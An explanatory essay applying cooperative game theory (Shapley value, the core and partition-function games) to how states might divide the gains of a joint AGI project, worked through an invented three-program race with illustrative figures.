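# Partition-function games and the value of coalitions in an AGI race

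## What coalition games assume, and what a joint AGI project is

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. In a joint AGI project, several states try to build such a system together. They pool money, chips and researchers, and agree on how to divide what the system earns. Any such project raises the questions of how much each state should get and whether some states would do better by leaving.

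Cooperative game theory, which studies groups that can sign binding agreements, has had standard answers to both questions since the 1950s. These answers start from one number for each possible group, the amount it could earn by itself. Such a number may not exist for states racing to AGI, because what three allies can earn may well depend on whether the states they left out race separately or unite against them. A more general device, the partition function, accounts for that dependence. It modifies the standard theory, so this section begins with the standard theory.

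### Open projects and allied clubs

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) uses the term "international AGI project" for one that several governments sponsor and meaningfully oversee. Forethought, a research organisation, defines AGI more strictly than most, as a system that does essentially all economically useful tasks more cheaply than people. Brundage's *My recent lecture at Berkeley* describes a similar project, a "CERN for AI" (named after the European physics laboratory), in which many countries and companies would pool their resources in a single civilian development effort.

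Proposals differ most on who may join. An open project admits any state that accepts its terms. Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, propose a global moratorium on developing advanced AI outside a single facility, with the benefits divided among all signatories. Powerful states such as the US and China could start the consortium, but they would have to commit early and credibly to letting every other nation join.

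An allied club admits some states and excludes rivals. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) argues for a US-led partnership of this kind between allied governments and private companies, partly on the grounds that allies would help the US gain a clear lead, which would reduce the pressure on the project to cut corners on safety.

Forethought compares a coalition of democracies with a global project under the United Nations and finds the coalition more feasible, with fewer concessions to authoritarian countries and less risk of stalemate in the Security Council. The coalition would also have less legitimacy and would be less likely to include China, whose exclusion could lead to racing or conflict. AI diplomacy generally involves a similar trade-off between cohesion and breadth. *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)* (2026), a study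 of a new international AI body, contrasts institutions that keep membership small to stay cohesive with institutions that accept thin common norms to gain more members. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) points out that clubs of aligned countries reach decisions more easily but may find it harder to enlist others later. That point is about bodies that set rules for AI, but it seems to apply to bodies that build it too.

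In practice, the distinction between an open project and an allied club is not sharp. Hausenloy and colleagues concede that inclusion may reduce security, and they suggest broad participation in the moratorium but narrow participation in the most advanced research. Forethought's preferred club would invite more members after its founding and encourage China to join. For game theory, it is enough to ask whether any capable state outside the agreement is still building AGI on its own once the project is running. An allied club has at least one such state by definition, while an open project that every state has joined has none.

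### Players, payoffs and the characteristic function

Each player in the games that follow is a program, meaning one state's effort to build AGI. We number the players 1 to $n$ and write $N$ for the full set. Any non-empty group $S$ of players is a coalition, and $N$ is the grand coalition. Players not in $S$ are outsiders. Three players can form seven coalitions: three singles, three pairs and the grand coalition.

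Serrano (2007), in *Cooperative Games*, distinguishes cooperative from non-cooperative game theory. Non-cooperative theory models individual players who can rely only on self-enforcing agreements, and its predictions can depend on small details such as who makes the first offer. Cooperative theory omits those details. It assumes that a coalition has formed and can obtain certain payoffs, then studies how the members divide them. This makes it more general, but it does not address whether states would honour an AGI treaty.

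A second assumption is that payoffs are transferable. Players can transfer benefit one for one, in practice with money, so a single total describes what a coalition can do. According to Kalai (2007), *Games in Coalitional Form*, this is accurate when each player's benefit from money simply adds to its benefit from everything else and the players have enough funds to make the transfers. States could share revenue this way, but it is much less obvious that they could transfer military security or a say over how the system behaves, and a state that loses those may not accept any sum as compensation. Transferable payoffs are therefore a simplifying assumption, and a division of the gains calculated this way depends on it.

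Given transferable payoffs, a characteristic function $v$ assigns each coalition $S$ one number, $v(S)$, its worth. This is the total that $S$ can earn and divide among its members. Grabisch and Funaki, in *A Coalition Formation Value for Games in Partition Function Form*, use a small example with three players:

- each player alone: $v(1) = v(2) = v(3) = 0$
- pairs: $v(12) = 80$, $v(13) = 60$, $v(23) = 40$
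- all three: $v(123) = 90$

The figures only illustrate the method and are not estimates for any real program. An equal split of the 90 would give each player 30. Player 1 could reasonably object, because both pairs that include it earn more than the pair that doesn't.

### The Shapley value

In 1953, Lloyd Shapley proposed dividing a coalition's worth according to what each player adds. Suppose the players join one at a time, and each receives its marginal contribution, the amount by which the coalition's worth rises when it joins. These contributions depend heavily on the order. If player 1 joins first, it gets nothing, because a single player earns 0. Player 2 then raises the worth from 0 to 80, and player 3 raises it from 80 to 90. In the reverse order, player 3 gets nothing, player 2 gets 40 and player 1 gets 50. The Shapley value is a player's average marginal contribution across all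 orders, with each order treated as equally likely. Shapley (1967), in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, described it as a player's expected marginal worth to a coalition that forms at random.

| Order of joining | Player 1 adds | Player 2 adds | Player 3 adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 0 | 80 | 10 |
| 1, 3, 2 | 0 | 30 | 60 |
| 2, 1, 3 | 80 | 0 | 10 |
| 2, 3, 1 | 50 | 0 | 40 |
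| 3, 1, 2 | 60 | 30 | 0 |
| 3, 2, 1 | 50 | 40 | 0 |
| Average | 40 | 30 | 20 |

Every row adds up to 90, so the averages do too. With more players the list of orders soon becomes unmanageable (ten players can join in over three million orders), and it is easier to sum over coalitions. Write $s$ for the number of players in $S$. The Shapley value of player $i$ is

$$\phi_i(v) = \sum_{S \ni i} \frac{(s-1)!\,(n-s)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S) - v(S \setminus \{i\})\bigr]$$

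The bracket is what $i$ adds to the rest of $S$. The fraction in front is the share of orders in which exactly the other members of $S$ arrive before $i$. For three players, it equals 1/3 when $i$ arrives first, 1/6 for each pair that includes $i$, and 1/3 when $i$ arrives last. Player 1 therefore gets $\tfrac{1}{3}(0) + \tfrac{1}{6}(80) + \tfrac{1}{6}(60) + \tfrac{1}{3}(90 - 40) = 40$, as in the table.

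Why this average and not some other? The usual defence is a list of four axioms that no other division rule satisfies together:

- Efficiency: the payments add up to $v(N)$, with nothing left over.
- Symmetry: two players who add the same amount to every coalition get the same payment.
- Additivity: if the players take part in two games at once, each player's payment in the combined game is the sum of its payments in the two.
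- Null player: a player who adds nothing to any coalition gets nothing.

Shapley's own list of axioms was shorter. According to the Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Shapley value*, a single efficiency axiom covered both the first and the last. Under that axiom, if only the members of some group ever affect what any coalition earns, those members together receive the group's full worth.

Splitting the example into simpler games shows how the axioms determine the answer. In the first game, players 1 and 2 produce 80 if both are present and nothing otherwise, while player 3 makes no difference. By the null player axiom player 3 gets nothing, and by symmetry and efficiency the other two get 40 each. The same reasoning splits the 60 that players 1 and 3 produce into 30 each, and the 40 that players 2 and 3 produce into 20 each. These three pieces add up to 180, but the grand coalition earns only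 90, so a fourth piece of −90 is needed. It appears only when all three players are present, and by symmetry each gets −30. By additivity, each player's payoff is the sum of their shares, so player 1 gets 40 + 30 − 30 = 40, player 2 gets 40 + 20 − 30 = 30, and player 3 gets 30 + 20 − 30 = 20. Any game with a characteristic function can be split into pieces like these, so only one rule satisfies the axioms.

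### The core

Some players may still reject a fair division if they can do better by leaving. The core is the set of divisions that no coalition could improve on by leaving. Serrano presents the core mainly as a prediction of what players will accept and the Shapley value mainly as a recommendation of what they ought to get, though he admits this is a simplification.

Write $x_i$ for the payment to player $i$. A division belongs to the core if the payments add up to $v(N)$ and every coalition gets at least its own worth. In the example, with $x_1 + x_2 + x_3 = 90$, the conditions are:

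- $x_1 + x_2 \ge 80$
- $x_1 + x_3 \ge 60$
- $x_2 + x_3 \ge 40$
- $x_1 \ge 0$, $x_2 \ge 0$, $x_3 \ge 0$

The Shapley value (40, 30, 20) violates the first condition. Players 1 and 2 get 70 between them but could earn 80 as a pair, so they could each get 5 more by leaving player 3 out. The other conditions hold. Players 1 and 3 get exactly the 60 they could earn as a pair, players 2 and 3 get 50 when they could earn only 40, and nobody gets less than zero. The first condition fails because player 3 gets 20 but adds only 10 when it joins the other two. Its payment is higher than 10 because the average also counts the orders in which it arrives second and adds 60 or 40.

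Only one division is in the core, (50, 30, 10). Players 1 and 2 need at least 80 of the 90, so player 3 can have at most 10. By the same reasoning, player 2 can have at most 30 and player 1 at most 50. These caps add up to 90, so each player must get exactly that much. If the grand coalition were worth 89 instead of 90, the core would be empty, because some pair could do better by leaving whatever agreement the three players reached. Empty cores are common. In a majority vote among three players over a prize of 1, any two can take the whole prize, but every split among the three leaves some pair with less than 1.

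The Shapley value can therefore lie outside the core, even in a game this small. Kalai reports that this never happens in a convex game, one where a player's marginal contribution never shrinks as the coalition it joins grows. The example is not convex, because player 1 adds 80 to player 2 alone but only 50 to players 2 and 3 together.

### One number, whatever the outsiders do

The analysis so far has taken the seven worths as given. The entry $v(1) = 0$ is what player 1 earns alone. A characteristic function assigns each coalition only one number, so this entry is the same whether players 2 and 3 work separately or together. Serrano explicitly assumes that the actions of outsiders cannot prevent a coalition from achieving the payoffs the function assigns to it. He mentions more general models but sets them aside.

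The assumption that a coalition's worth doesn't depend on what outsiders do is often harmless. When firms that sell in separate markets merge to save on overheads, the amount two of them save doesn't depend on whether the others merge. The same is true in Kalai's market games, where each trader brings a bundle of goods and a coalition's worth is the most its members can get by trading their own goods among themselves. Kalai also gives the case of three municipalities that need water purification plants. Two of them can build separate plants for 20 million and 30 million or share one for 40 million, and they save 10 million by sharing whatever the third builds. In parliamentary voting, the rules guarantee that the assumption holds, since a majority can pass its bill however the other parties align.

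This assumption fails when coalitions interfere with each other. The standard example is firms that sell the same good in one market. Grabisch and Funaki use such a model, in which a group's profit depends on how many rival groups there are.

A race looks much more like the single market than like the water plants. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) describes AI development as a race among actors who want, or claim to want, to slow down but cannot, because the others would overtake them and they would lose their upside. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) also refers to a "global race". If this is right, a program's earnings depend on its position relative to its rivals. Rivals who pool their chips and researchers will presumably move at a different speed from rivals who work separately, so their decision to pool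 would change the program's worth even if the program itself stayed the same.

In arguing for the US-led partnership, *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* warns that allies could withhold their resources from a US-only project and pool them in a joint project of their own. That project might then compete with the American one, which would lose ground to China either way. In coalition-game terms, the worth of the US alone depends on whether its allies form a coalition without it.

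None of this is a measurement, and some of the gains from AGI may not depend on position. Hausenloy and colleagues expect the first outputs of their consortium to be scientific results, such as medical breakthroughs, which cost little or nothing to share with one more country. A cure works equally well whether its discoverers finished first or third. For gains like that, one number per coalition could be enough. The difficulty comes from the gains that depend on being ahead, such as market share, military advantage, and influence over what comes next.

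The worth of the grand coalition doesn't depend on how outsiders behave, since it has none. But dividing an open project's earnings by either the Shapley value or the core also requires the worths of smaller coalitions. A modeller could assign each of those a single number by assuming that outsiders always act to hurt the coalition as much as possible, but the number would then reflect the assumption as much as the coalition. In the joining orders used to calculate the Shapley value, player 1 collects $v(1)$ when it arrives first. In a race, unlike in separate markets, that payment may depend on whether players 2 and 3 are already working together, which the joining order doesn't specify.

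## The partition function of a three-program race

A theory of racing programs must record how the programs outside a coalition are grouped. In *N‐person games in partition function form*, Thrall and Lucas (1963) replaced the single worth of each coalition with a partition function, which is defined on every way of dividing the players into coalitions. They worked out the results for all games with up to three players. The characteristic function is a special case of the partition function.

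### Embedded coalitions

A complete list of who works with whom is a coalition structure, also called a partition. Every player belongs to exactly one coalition on the list, and a player working alone counts as a coalition of one. Three players, A, B and C, have five coalition structures:

- A, B and C all separate
- A separate, B and C together
- B separate, A and C together
- C separate, A and B together
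- all three together

An embedded coalition is a pair $(S, \pi)$, where $\pi$ is a coalition structure and $S$ is one of its coalitions. A working alone while B and C work separately is therefore a different embedded coalition from A working alone while B and C work together. A partition function $v$ gives each embedded coalition a worth, $v(S, \pi)$. If every coalition has the same worth in all the structures that contain it, $v$ depends only on $S$ and reduces to a characteristic function.

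International treaties are a standard example. Macho-Stadler, Pérez-Castrillo and Wettstein (2017), in *Extensions of the Shapley value for Environments with Externalities*, observe that the members' gain depends on whether the non-members form their own union or act alone. Chander (2015), in *A Farsighted Stable Set for Partition Function Games*, mentions the Kyoto Protocol, whose signatories' payoffs depended partly on what the non-signatories did.

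Payoffs are still transferable, but only within a coalition. If A races against B and C together, B can pay C but not A. A coalition's worth does not depend on how its members divide it. Montero (2021), in *Coalition Formation in Games with Externalities*, makes this assumption, like most of the literature, and notes that it would be inappropriate under moral hazard, where members can hold back effort without the others noticing. That could easily happen in a joint AGI project. A state that expected a small share might keep its best researchers at home, and the project would then earn less than its listed worth.

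### The race and its ten entries

The example used from here on is an invented race between three programs. Its figures illustrate the method and estimate nothing. Program A has capability 2, and programs B and C have capability 1 each. Capability stands for whatever moves a program forward, such as chips, researchers and money, and programs that merge add theirs together. The race has three rules:

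- A coalition's chance of winning is proportional to the cube of its pooled capability.
- The winner takes a prize worth 175, and the others get nothing.
- If more than one program or coalition is running, there is a 20% chance that everybody loses everything, perhaps because the racers skipped safety tests. A single project of all three avoids this risk.

Racers therefore share an expected $0.8 \times 175 = 140$. Write $c(S)$ for the pooled capability of coalition $S$. If the structure $\pi$ contains at least two coalitions, then

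$$v(S, \pi) = 140 \times \frac{c(S)^3}{\sum_{T \in \pi} c(T)^3}$$

The sum in the denominator runs over all the coalitions in the race, including $S$ itself.

When all three race separately, the cubes of their capabilities are 8, 1 and 1, so A gets eight tenths of 140, or 112, and B and C get 14 each. If B and C merge, their pooled capability is 2, the same as A's, so the two sides get 70 each. If A and B merge, their capability is 3 against C's 1. The cubes are 27 and 1, so AB gets 27/28 of 140, or 135, and C gets 5. Because B and C are equally capable, a merger of A and C likewise gets 135 and leaves B with 5. If all three merge, nobody is racing and the project earns the full 175.

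| Coalition structure | Cubes of capability | Worths |
|---|---|---|
| A, B and C separate | 8, 1, 1 | A 112, B 14, C 14 |
| A against BC | 8, 8 | A 70, BC 70 |
| AB against C | 27, 1 | AB 135, C 5 |
| AC against B | 27, 1 | AC 135, B 5 |
| ABC together | no race | ABC 175 |

Because capability is cubed, doubling a coalition's capability multiplies its weight in the race by eight. If the chance of winning were proportional to capability instead, A would have half of the total in the first two rows and would expect 70 in both, so a merger of B and C would not affect A.

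Each of the four racing rows adds up to 140, so a merger of two programs only redistributes that total. B and C earn a combined 28 when separate and 70 when merged, and the extra 42 comes entirely from A. Only a merger of all three raises the total, adding 35 by removing the 20% risk.

Every entry is an expected value. A's 112, for example, is a 64% chance of 175 and a 36% chance of nothing. Treating this as equivalent to a certain 112 assumes that states are indifferent to risk, which seems doubtful for a prize of this kind. The rules also count a disaster as zero, no worse for A than losing to B. If a disaster did lasting damage to all three states, the racing entries should be lower and the gain from a single project larger than 35.

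### Two answers for A alone

A alone is worth 112 if B and C race separately and 70 if they race together. B and C are each worth 14 alone if the other two programs race separately and 5 if they race together. Each pair has only one value, because the third program has no other program left to join.

The Shapley formula takes a single value for $v(A)$ but doesn't determine which one to use. A's share includes one third of $v(A)$, which is about 37 if $v(A)$ is 112 and about 23 if it is 70. The choice also affects B and C. When B joins right after A, it adds $135 - v(A)$, so a higher $v(A)$ leaves less for B to add, and the same is true of C. Replacing 112 with 70, with everything else fixed, shifts 14 from A to the other two, 7 to each.

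Marginal contributions to larger coalitions have the same problem. De Clippel and Serrano (2005) stress in *Marginal Contributions and Externalities in the Value* that a player's contribution depends on where it goes after leaving. Suppose A and B are in a coalition worth 135, and B leaves. If B then races alone, A is left with 112, so B's contribution was 23. If B joins C, A is left with 70, so B's contribution was 65.

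Economists have proposed many extended values for games with this problem, but Casajus, Funaki and Huettner (2025), in *Balanced contributions, consistency, and value for games with externalities*, say it is still unclear which to use.

The core has the same problem. If the 175 is divided so that A gets 90, A would do better by leaving if B and C then raced separately, but worse if they stayed together. Whether the division is stable therefore depends on what A expects them to do.

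### Assuming that outsiders do their worst

The older way to get a single number is to assume that outsiders do their worst, and it has two classic versions. A coalition's alpha value is the most it can guarantee itself whatever the outsiders do. Its beta value is the least the outsiders can hold it to when it responds as well as it can. Atay and Trudeau (2024), in *Optimistic and pessimistic approaches for cooperative games*, object that both definitions treat the outsiders as actively trying to hurt the coalition.

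In the race table, the only thing outsiders can choose is how to group themselves, so the shortcut amounts to taking each coalition's lowest entry. Lucas and Maceli (1977), in *Discrete Partition Function Games*, define the value of a single player this way, as its lowest payoff over all the groupings of the others. For the race, this gives:

- each program alone: A 70, B 5, C 5
- pairs: AB 135, AC 135, BC 70
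- all three: ABC 175

These seven numbers form an ordinary characteristic function, so the Shapley value and the core apply to it directly. The numbers are the right ones for some purposes, such as finding the least A's government can count on outside any agreement, which is 70.

But the shortcut discards the first row of the table, in which all three programs race separately. The programs' lowest figures add up to 80, while three separate programs earn a total of 140. No coalition structure produces all three worst cases at once, because A's occurs when B and C are together and B's occurs when A and C are together. The lowest figures therefore imply that a single project gains $175 - 80 = 95$ over three separate programs, when the actual gain is $175 - 140 = 35$.

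The shortcut also assumes that the outsiders arrange themselves to minimise the coalition's payoff, "regardless of their own interest", as Montero puts it. That does no harm in this race, because B and C raise their joint earnings from 28 to 70 by merging, so A has good reason to expect them to merge. But suppose that merging required B and C to move laboratories and share secrets, which would reduce their joint earnings by 50. They would then net only 20 together, less than the 28 they earn apart, and would have no reason to merge, yet the shortcut would still assign A a value of 70.

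Atay and Trudeau avoid such empty threats by assuming that outsiders maximise their own joint benefit. This is more realistic, but they still assume that all the outsiders act jointly, so they do not address whether B and C would form a coalition. Grabisch (2010), in *The lattice of embedded subsets*, similarly reads the ordinary $v(S)$ as the amount $S$ earns against a single group made up of everyone else. He calls it more realistic to let the opponents be divided too.

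One can also assume the best, which gives A 112 and B and C 14 each. These values all occur in the same row, but A would be mistaken to rely on getting 112 when B and C can gain 42 by merging.

### Negative and positive externalities

When outsiders merge and a coalition's worth changes as a result, economists call the change an externality. The formal definition compares coalition structures. A structure $\pi$ is coarser than another structure $\pi'$ if every coalition in $\pi'$ lies inside some coalition in $\pi$, which means that one can get from $\pi'$ to $\pi$ by merging coalitions. De Clippel and Serrano then define the two kinds of game as follows:

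- A game has negative externalities if $v(S, \pi) \le v(S, \pi')$ for every coalition $S$ and every two structures containing $S$ in which $\pi$ is coarser than $\pi'$.
- A game has positive externalities if $v(S, \pi) \ge v(S, \pi')$ for all the same comparisons.

Only the single programs appear in more than one structure in the race table, so there are three comparisons to make. A falls from 112 to 70 when B and C merge, B falls from 14 to 5 when A and C merge, and C falls from 14 to 5 when A and B merge. Each merger lowers the value of the program left out, so the race has negative externalities. A loses the most in absolute terms, 42 compared with 9 each for B and C, but B and C each lose nearly two thirds of their value, while A loses three eighths.

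In one of Montero's small examples, the externality is positive instead. Three players earn 1 each when separate. If two of them merge, the pair earns 0, but the merger raises the outsider's earnings from 1 to 3. All three together earn 4. The sign of the externality depends on how the players compete, so a race with different rules could also have positive externalities.

Because the inequalities are weak, a game with no externalities satisfies both definitions. A game in which some mergers hurt outsiders and others help them satisfies neither. Chander says most applications fall into one class or the other.

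With four or more players, the definition does not compare every pair of structures. If a fourth program, D, joins the race, A might face a coalition of B and C, with D separate, or a coalition of B and D, with C separate. Neither structure is coarser than the other, so either could be worse for A, even in a game with negative externalities. In such a game, A always does worst when all its rivals unite and best when they all stay separate. The pessimistic shortcut is therefore easy to apply, because the lowest entry is always the one in which all the outsiders have united.

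Externalities concern the players left out of a merger. Montero distinguishes two properties that concern the merging players' own gains. A game is superadditive if two coalitions never lose in total by merging while the other coalitions stay the same. It is cohesive if the grand coalition earns at least as much as all the players together would earn in any other structure. The race has both properties. A and B earn 126 apart and 135 together, B and C earn 28 apart and 70 together, and bringing in the last outsider always raises the total from 140 to 175.

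A superadditive game without externalities is always cohesive, but one with externalities may not be. In another of Montero's examples, three players earn 3 each when separate, any pair earns 7 and leaves the third player with 0, and all three together earn 8. When two players merge, they gain 1 together, but the outsider loses 3. The pair and the outsider then gain another 1 by merging, which leaves the three with a total of 8, down from 9. In our race, the grand coalition comes out ahead only because it removes the risk of disaster. If that risk were zero, every row would add up to 175, and a single project would earn no more than the three rivals combined.

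### Counting the entries

The race table has ten worths, one for each embedded coalition, while a characteristic function for three players has seven. The difference grows quickly with the number of players.

Mathematicians call the number of ways to divide $n$ items into groups the Bell number $B_n$. The sequence begins $B_1 = 1$, $B_2 = 2$, $B_3 = 5$, $B_4 = 15$, $B_5 = 52$ and $B_6 = 203$. So $B_n$ counts the coalition structures of $n$ players. An embedded coalition is a structure with one of its coalitions singled out, and we can single one out by placing a token in it. Treat the token as an extra item, so that there are $n + 1$ items to group and $B_{n+1}$ ways to group them. In $B_n$ of these, the token sits by itself and picks out no coalition. In all the others, it marks exactly one. The number of embedded coalitions is therefore

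$$B_{n+1} - B_n$$

For three players, this is $15 - 5 = 10$, for four it is $52 - 15 = 37$, and for five it is $203 - 52 = 151$. Grabisch reaches the same count by another route, adding up the number of coalitions in every structure. Three players have one structure with a single coalition, three with two coalitions and one with three, and $1 + 6 + 3 = 10$. (His published totals are one higher, 11, 38 and 152, because he adds an artificial empty element for mathematical convenience.)

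| Players | Coalitions | Coalition structures | Embedded coalitions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7 | 5 | 10 |
| 4 | 15 | 15 | 37 |
| 5 | 31 | 52 | 151 |
| 10 | 1,023 | 115,975 | 562,595 |

A program acting alone can have a different value for each way its rivals might group themselves. There are two such groupings in a race with three programs, five with four, and fifteen with five.

Even a small partition-function table is hard to estimate. Lucas and Maceli discuss an early attempt, from a 1975 book by McDonald on business strategy, involving three American companies, General Telephone, Hughes and Western Union, that were deciding whether to launch communications satellites together. McDonald checked his figures with experts close to the decisions, but Lucas and Maceli still call them very crude, partly because they include benefits that are difficult to quantify, such as corporate image. In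 his figures, each company earns the same alone whether or not the other two combine. The table therefore shows no externalities, and an ordinary characteristic function would have held the same information. There may have been no externalities, or the estimates may have been too rough to show them.

The alternative is to generate the entries from a formula, as the race does. Its ten worths follow from six numbers (three capabilities, the exponent, the prize and the risk). A five-program version would need only eight to produce all 151 entries. The entries are then only as good as the formula, and some are sensitive to it. If the chance of winning depended on the square of capability instead of the cube, A would still earn 70 against B and C together, but about 93 instead of 112 against them separately. The harm their merger does to A would fall from 42 to about 23.

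## When a merger among outsiders hurts a coalition and when it helps

In the race table, every merger hurts the program it leaves out, but this result depends on the rules of the race, and other plausible rules reverse it. Whether a merger hurts or helps the program left out depends on how much programs gain by pooling capability, whether extra racers bring extra danger, how hard racers push when they have fewer rivals, and how much knowledge leaks between them. Like the original race, the variants used here are invented to illustrate the method and are not estimates.

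### Returns to pooling

The original race cubes capability. Suppose instead that a coalition's chance of winning is proportional to its capability raised to some power $r$. A has capability 2, so its chance of winning is

$$\frac{2^r}{2^r + 2} \ \text{ against B and C separately}, \qquad \frac{2^r}{2^r + 2^r} = \frac{1}{2} \ \text{ against B and C together.}$$

The first is larger than one half when $2^r > 2$, so the merger hurts A if $r$ is above 1, makes no difference if $r$ equals 1, and helps A if $r$ is below 1. The cut-off is the same whatever the outsiders' capabilities. When programs with capabilities $x$ and $y$ merge, $(x+y)^r$ replaces $x^r + y^r$ in the denominator, and $(x+y)^r$ is larger exactly when $r$ is above 1.

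| Power $r$ | A, rivals separate | A, rivals united | B and C in total, separate | B and C united |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 58 | 70 | 82 | 70 |
| 1 | 70 | 70 | 70 | 70 |
| 2 | 93 | 70 | 47 | 70 |
| 3 | 112 | 70 | 28 | 70 |

At $r = 0.5$ A would welcome the merger, but the total is still 140, so B and C would lose 12 and would presumably stay apart. When the racers compete for a fixed total, outsiders want only mergers that hurt A, and a merger can benefit everyone only if it raises the total.

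One argument for a high $r$ in a real race comes from *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022), a preliminary draft about technology races between states. Stafford and Trager contrast adding warheads to an arsenal, where each one matters less than the last, with developing the first weapon, where almost succeeding is worth little. They think the race to transformative AI looks more like the second. But their argument is about the value of completing the technology, while $r$ measures how quickly a program's odds improve as it gets bigger, and one can be high while the other is low.

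The value of $r$ depends on how much sooner a bigger program finishes and how much finishing sooner improves its odds. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, puts numbers on both in a model of AI labs that compete for a commercial prize while sharing a risk of catastrophe. Research has diminishing returns in the model, so quadrupling the computing power a lab spends on it only doubles the pace at a given level of capability. A lab that cuts its research effort from 50% of its computing power to 25% arrives after 22.1 months instead of 18. The contest has a sensitivity of 0.075 per month, which in the usual logit form means that each month of lead multiplies a lab's odds by about 1.08. A lead of 4.1 months therefore multiplies them by about 1.36, compared with 8 in the original race. A factor of 1.36 corresponds to an $r$ of about 0.44, well below 1, and at that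 value a merger of B and C would help A.

This is weak evidence about real programs. Gan chose the sensitivity, rather than measuring it, so that the model's racing labs would put half their computing power into research. If a lead of weeks decided the race, $r$ would be much higher. Still, the evidence for the cube is no better, and a reader who finds the negative sign obvious is probably assuming a steep contest.

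### Why cartels welcome each other's mergers

The standard example of a positive externality is Cournot competition, in which firms selling the same good choose how much to produce and the price falls as total output rises. Casajus and colleagues use it to illustrate games with externalities. Suppose the firms have grouped themselves into $k$ cartels, and let $m$ be the difference between the highest price any buyer would pay and the cost of making one unit. In equilibrium each cartel sells $m/(k+1)$ units and earns the same amount on each, so its profit is

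$$\frac{m^2}{(k+1)^2}$$

Each cartel's profit depends only on the number of cartels, and it rises as that number falls. With $m = 12$, three separate firms earn 9 each. If two of them merge, the pair earns 16 in total, and the outsider also earns 16. A single cartel of all three earns 36.

The outsider gains 7 from a merger it took no part in, because the merged pair cuts its output and the price rises for everyone. The merged pair earns less than the 18 its two firms earned in total when separate.

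A Cournot cartel differs from a coalition of AGI programs in two ways. First, firms that merge only stop competing with each other, so a cartel of two is no stronger than a single firm. The equivalent in the race is $r = 0$, where every coalition has the same chance whatever its size, and A's chance would rise from a third to a half if B and C merged. Second, competition between cartels reduces total profit, so total earnings rise from 27 to 32 to 36 as the firms combine, while the total in the race table stays fixed until all three programs join.

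Real AGI programs may involve both product competition and a race. Two developers that sell similar AI services could charge more after two others merged, even if the merger reduced their chances of reaching AGI first. Whether the merger helps or hurts A would then depend on how much of A's payoff comes from selling products and how much from winning the race.

### Danger from the number of racers

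The race table has a 20% chance of disaster with either two or three racers. Suppose the risk depends on the number. Let $s_3$ be the chance of avoiding disaster when three programs race and $s_2$ the chance when two do, and return to $r = 3$, where A wins 80% of the time against separate rivals and 50% of the time against united ones. A's worth is $175 \times 0.8 \times s_3$ before B and C merge and $175 \times 0.5 \times s_2$ afterwards. The merger hurts A only if

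$$0.8\,s_3 > 0.5\,s_2, \quad \text{that is, if} \quad \frac{s_3}{s_2} > 0.625$$

If two racers have an 80% chance of avoiding disaster, A would welcome a merger of B and C only if having a third racer lowered that chance below 50%. If each racer independently carried the same risk of causing a disaster, $s_3/s_2$ would equal one minus that risk, so each program would have to be more than 37.5% likely to cause a disaster by itself. These are large risks, but when they are present, a merger can benefit everyone. With $s_2 = 0.8$ and $s_3 = 0.45$, A's worth rises from 63 to 70 when B and C merge, and the combined worth of B and C rises from about 16 to 70.

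When A and C merge and leave B out, the cut-off is lower, at about 0.36, because B's chance of winning falls much further, from 1/10 to 1/28. If $s_3/s_2$ is between 0.36 and 0.625, the merger of B and C helps A, while the other two mergers still hurt the program left out. The externalities in such a game are therefore neither all negative nor all positive.

These cut-offs treat a disaster as no worse than losing the race. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, allow the cost of losing control of a superintelligent system to exceed the whole value of winning, and this changes the result a great deal. If a disaster costs A an amount equal to $d$ times the prize, the merger hurts A only if

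$$\frac{s_3}{s_2} > \frac{0.5 + d}{0.8 + d}$$

| Cost of disaster to A | Cut-off for $s_3/s_2$ | Risk with three racers above which the merger helps A, if it is 20% with two |
|---|---|---|
| Same as losing | 0.625 | 50% |
| Prize lost once over | 0.833 | 33% |
| Prize lost ten times over | 0.972 | 22% |

In the last row, an increase in risk of about two percentage points is enough to make A prefer that its rivals unite. Two governments that agree on the odds of the race could therefore disagree about the sign of the externality because one fears disaster more.

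Alternatively, the number of racers may have no direct effect on the danger. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) make the chance of disaster depend only on the leading firm's technology, so a rival close behind adds nothing to it. The effect of a merger then depends on who merges. B and C together only match A's capability, so their merger need not advance the frontier faster than A already was. A merger of A and B creates a program with capability 3. If it advanced faster than A would have alone, C would face both worse odds and a more dangerous race.

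### Fewer rivals and the effort they put in

So far we have treated the danger as fixed, but racers can affect it by how they divide their resources between speed and safety. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2016) built the model that most later work starts from, in which several separate teams each decide once how much safety to sacrifice for speed. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* restates their result that it can be rational for each team to cut safety to win, even though this leaves a high risk of a calamity in which nobody wins. Extra teams can raise that risk.

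Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, come closer to describing a merger. They hold the industry's total resources fixed and vary the number of firms that share them. With more firms, a larger share of the resources goes into speed, AGI arrives sooner, and the risk of doom once it arrives is higher. Above a critical number, firms keep racing even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value for them. Dziuda explains that a catastrophe would harm a firm whether or not it had stayed in the market, so it may as well try to win (quoted in University of Chicago Harris School, 2026). The same applies to a state considering leaving an AGI race, because leaving would not protect it from the others' accidents.

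In Gan's model, too, each lab races harder when there are more labs, because each counts only its own share of the danger its speed creates. This assumes that the industry's total danger at a given research effort doesn't depend on the number of labs. If each lab brings a fixed danger of its own, adding labs can make each one slow down, but total risk still rises in the cases Gan calculates. Three racing labs get through the dangerous period in 18 months with a 75% chance of catastrophe, while a common rule that maximised their joint payoff would stretch the period to 69 months and cut the chance to about 4%. Gan takes the 18 months and the 75% from a published scenario and calls the calibration illustrative.

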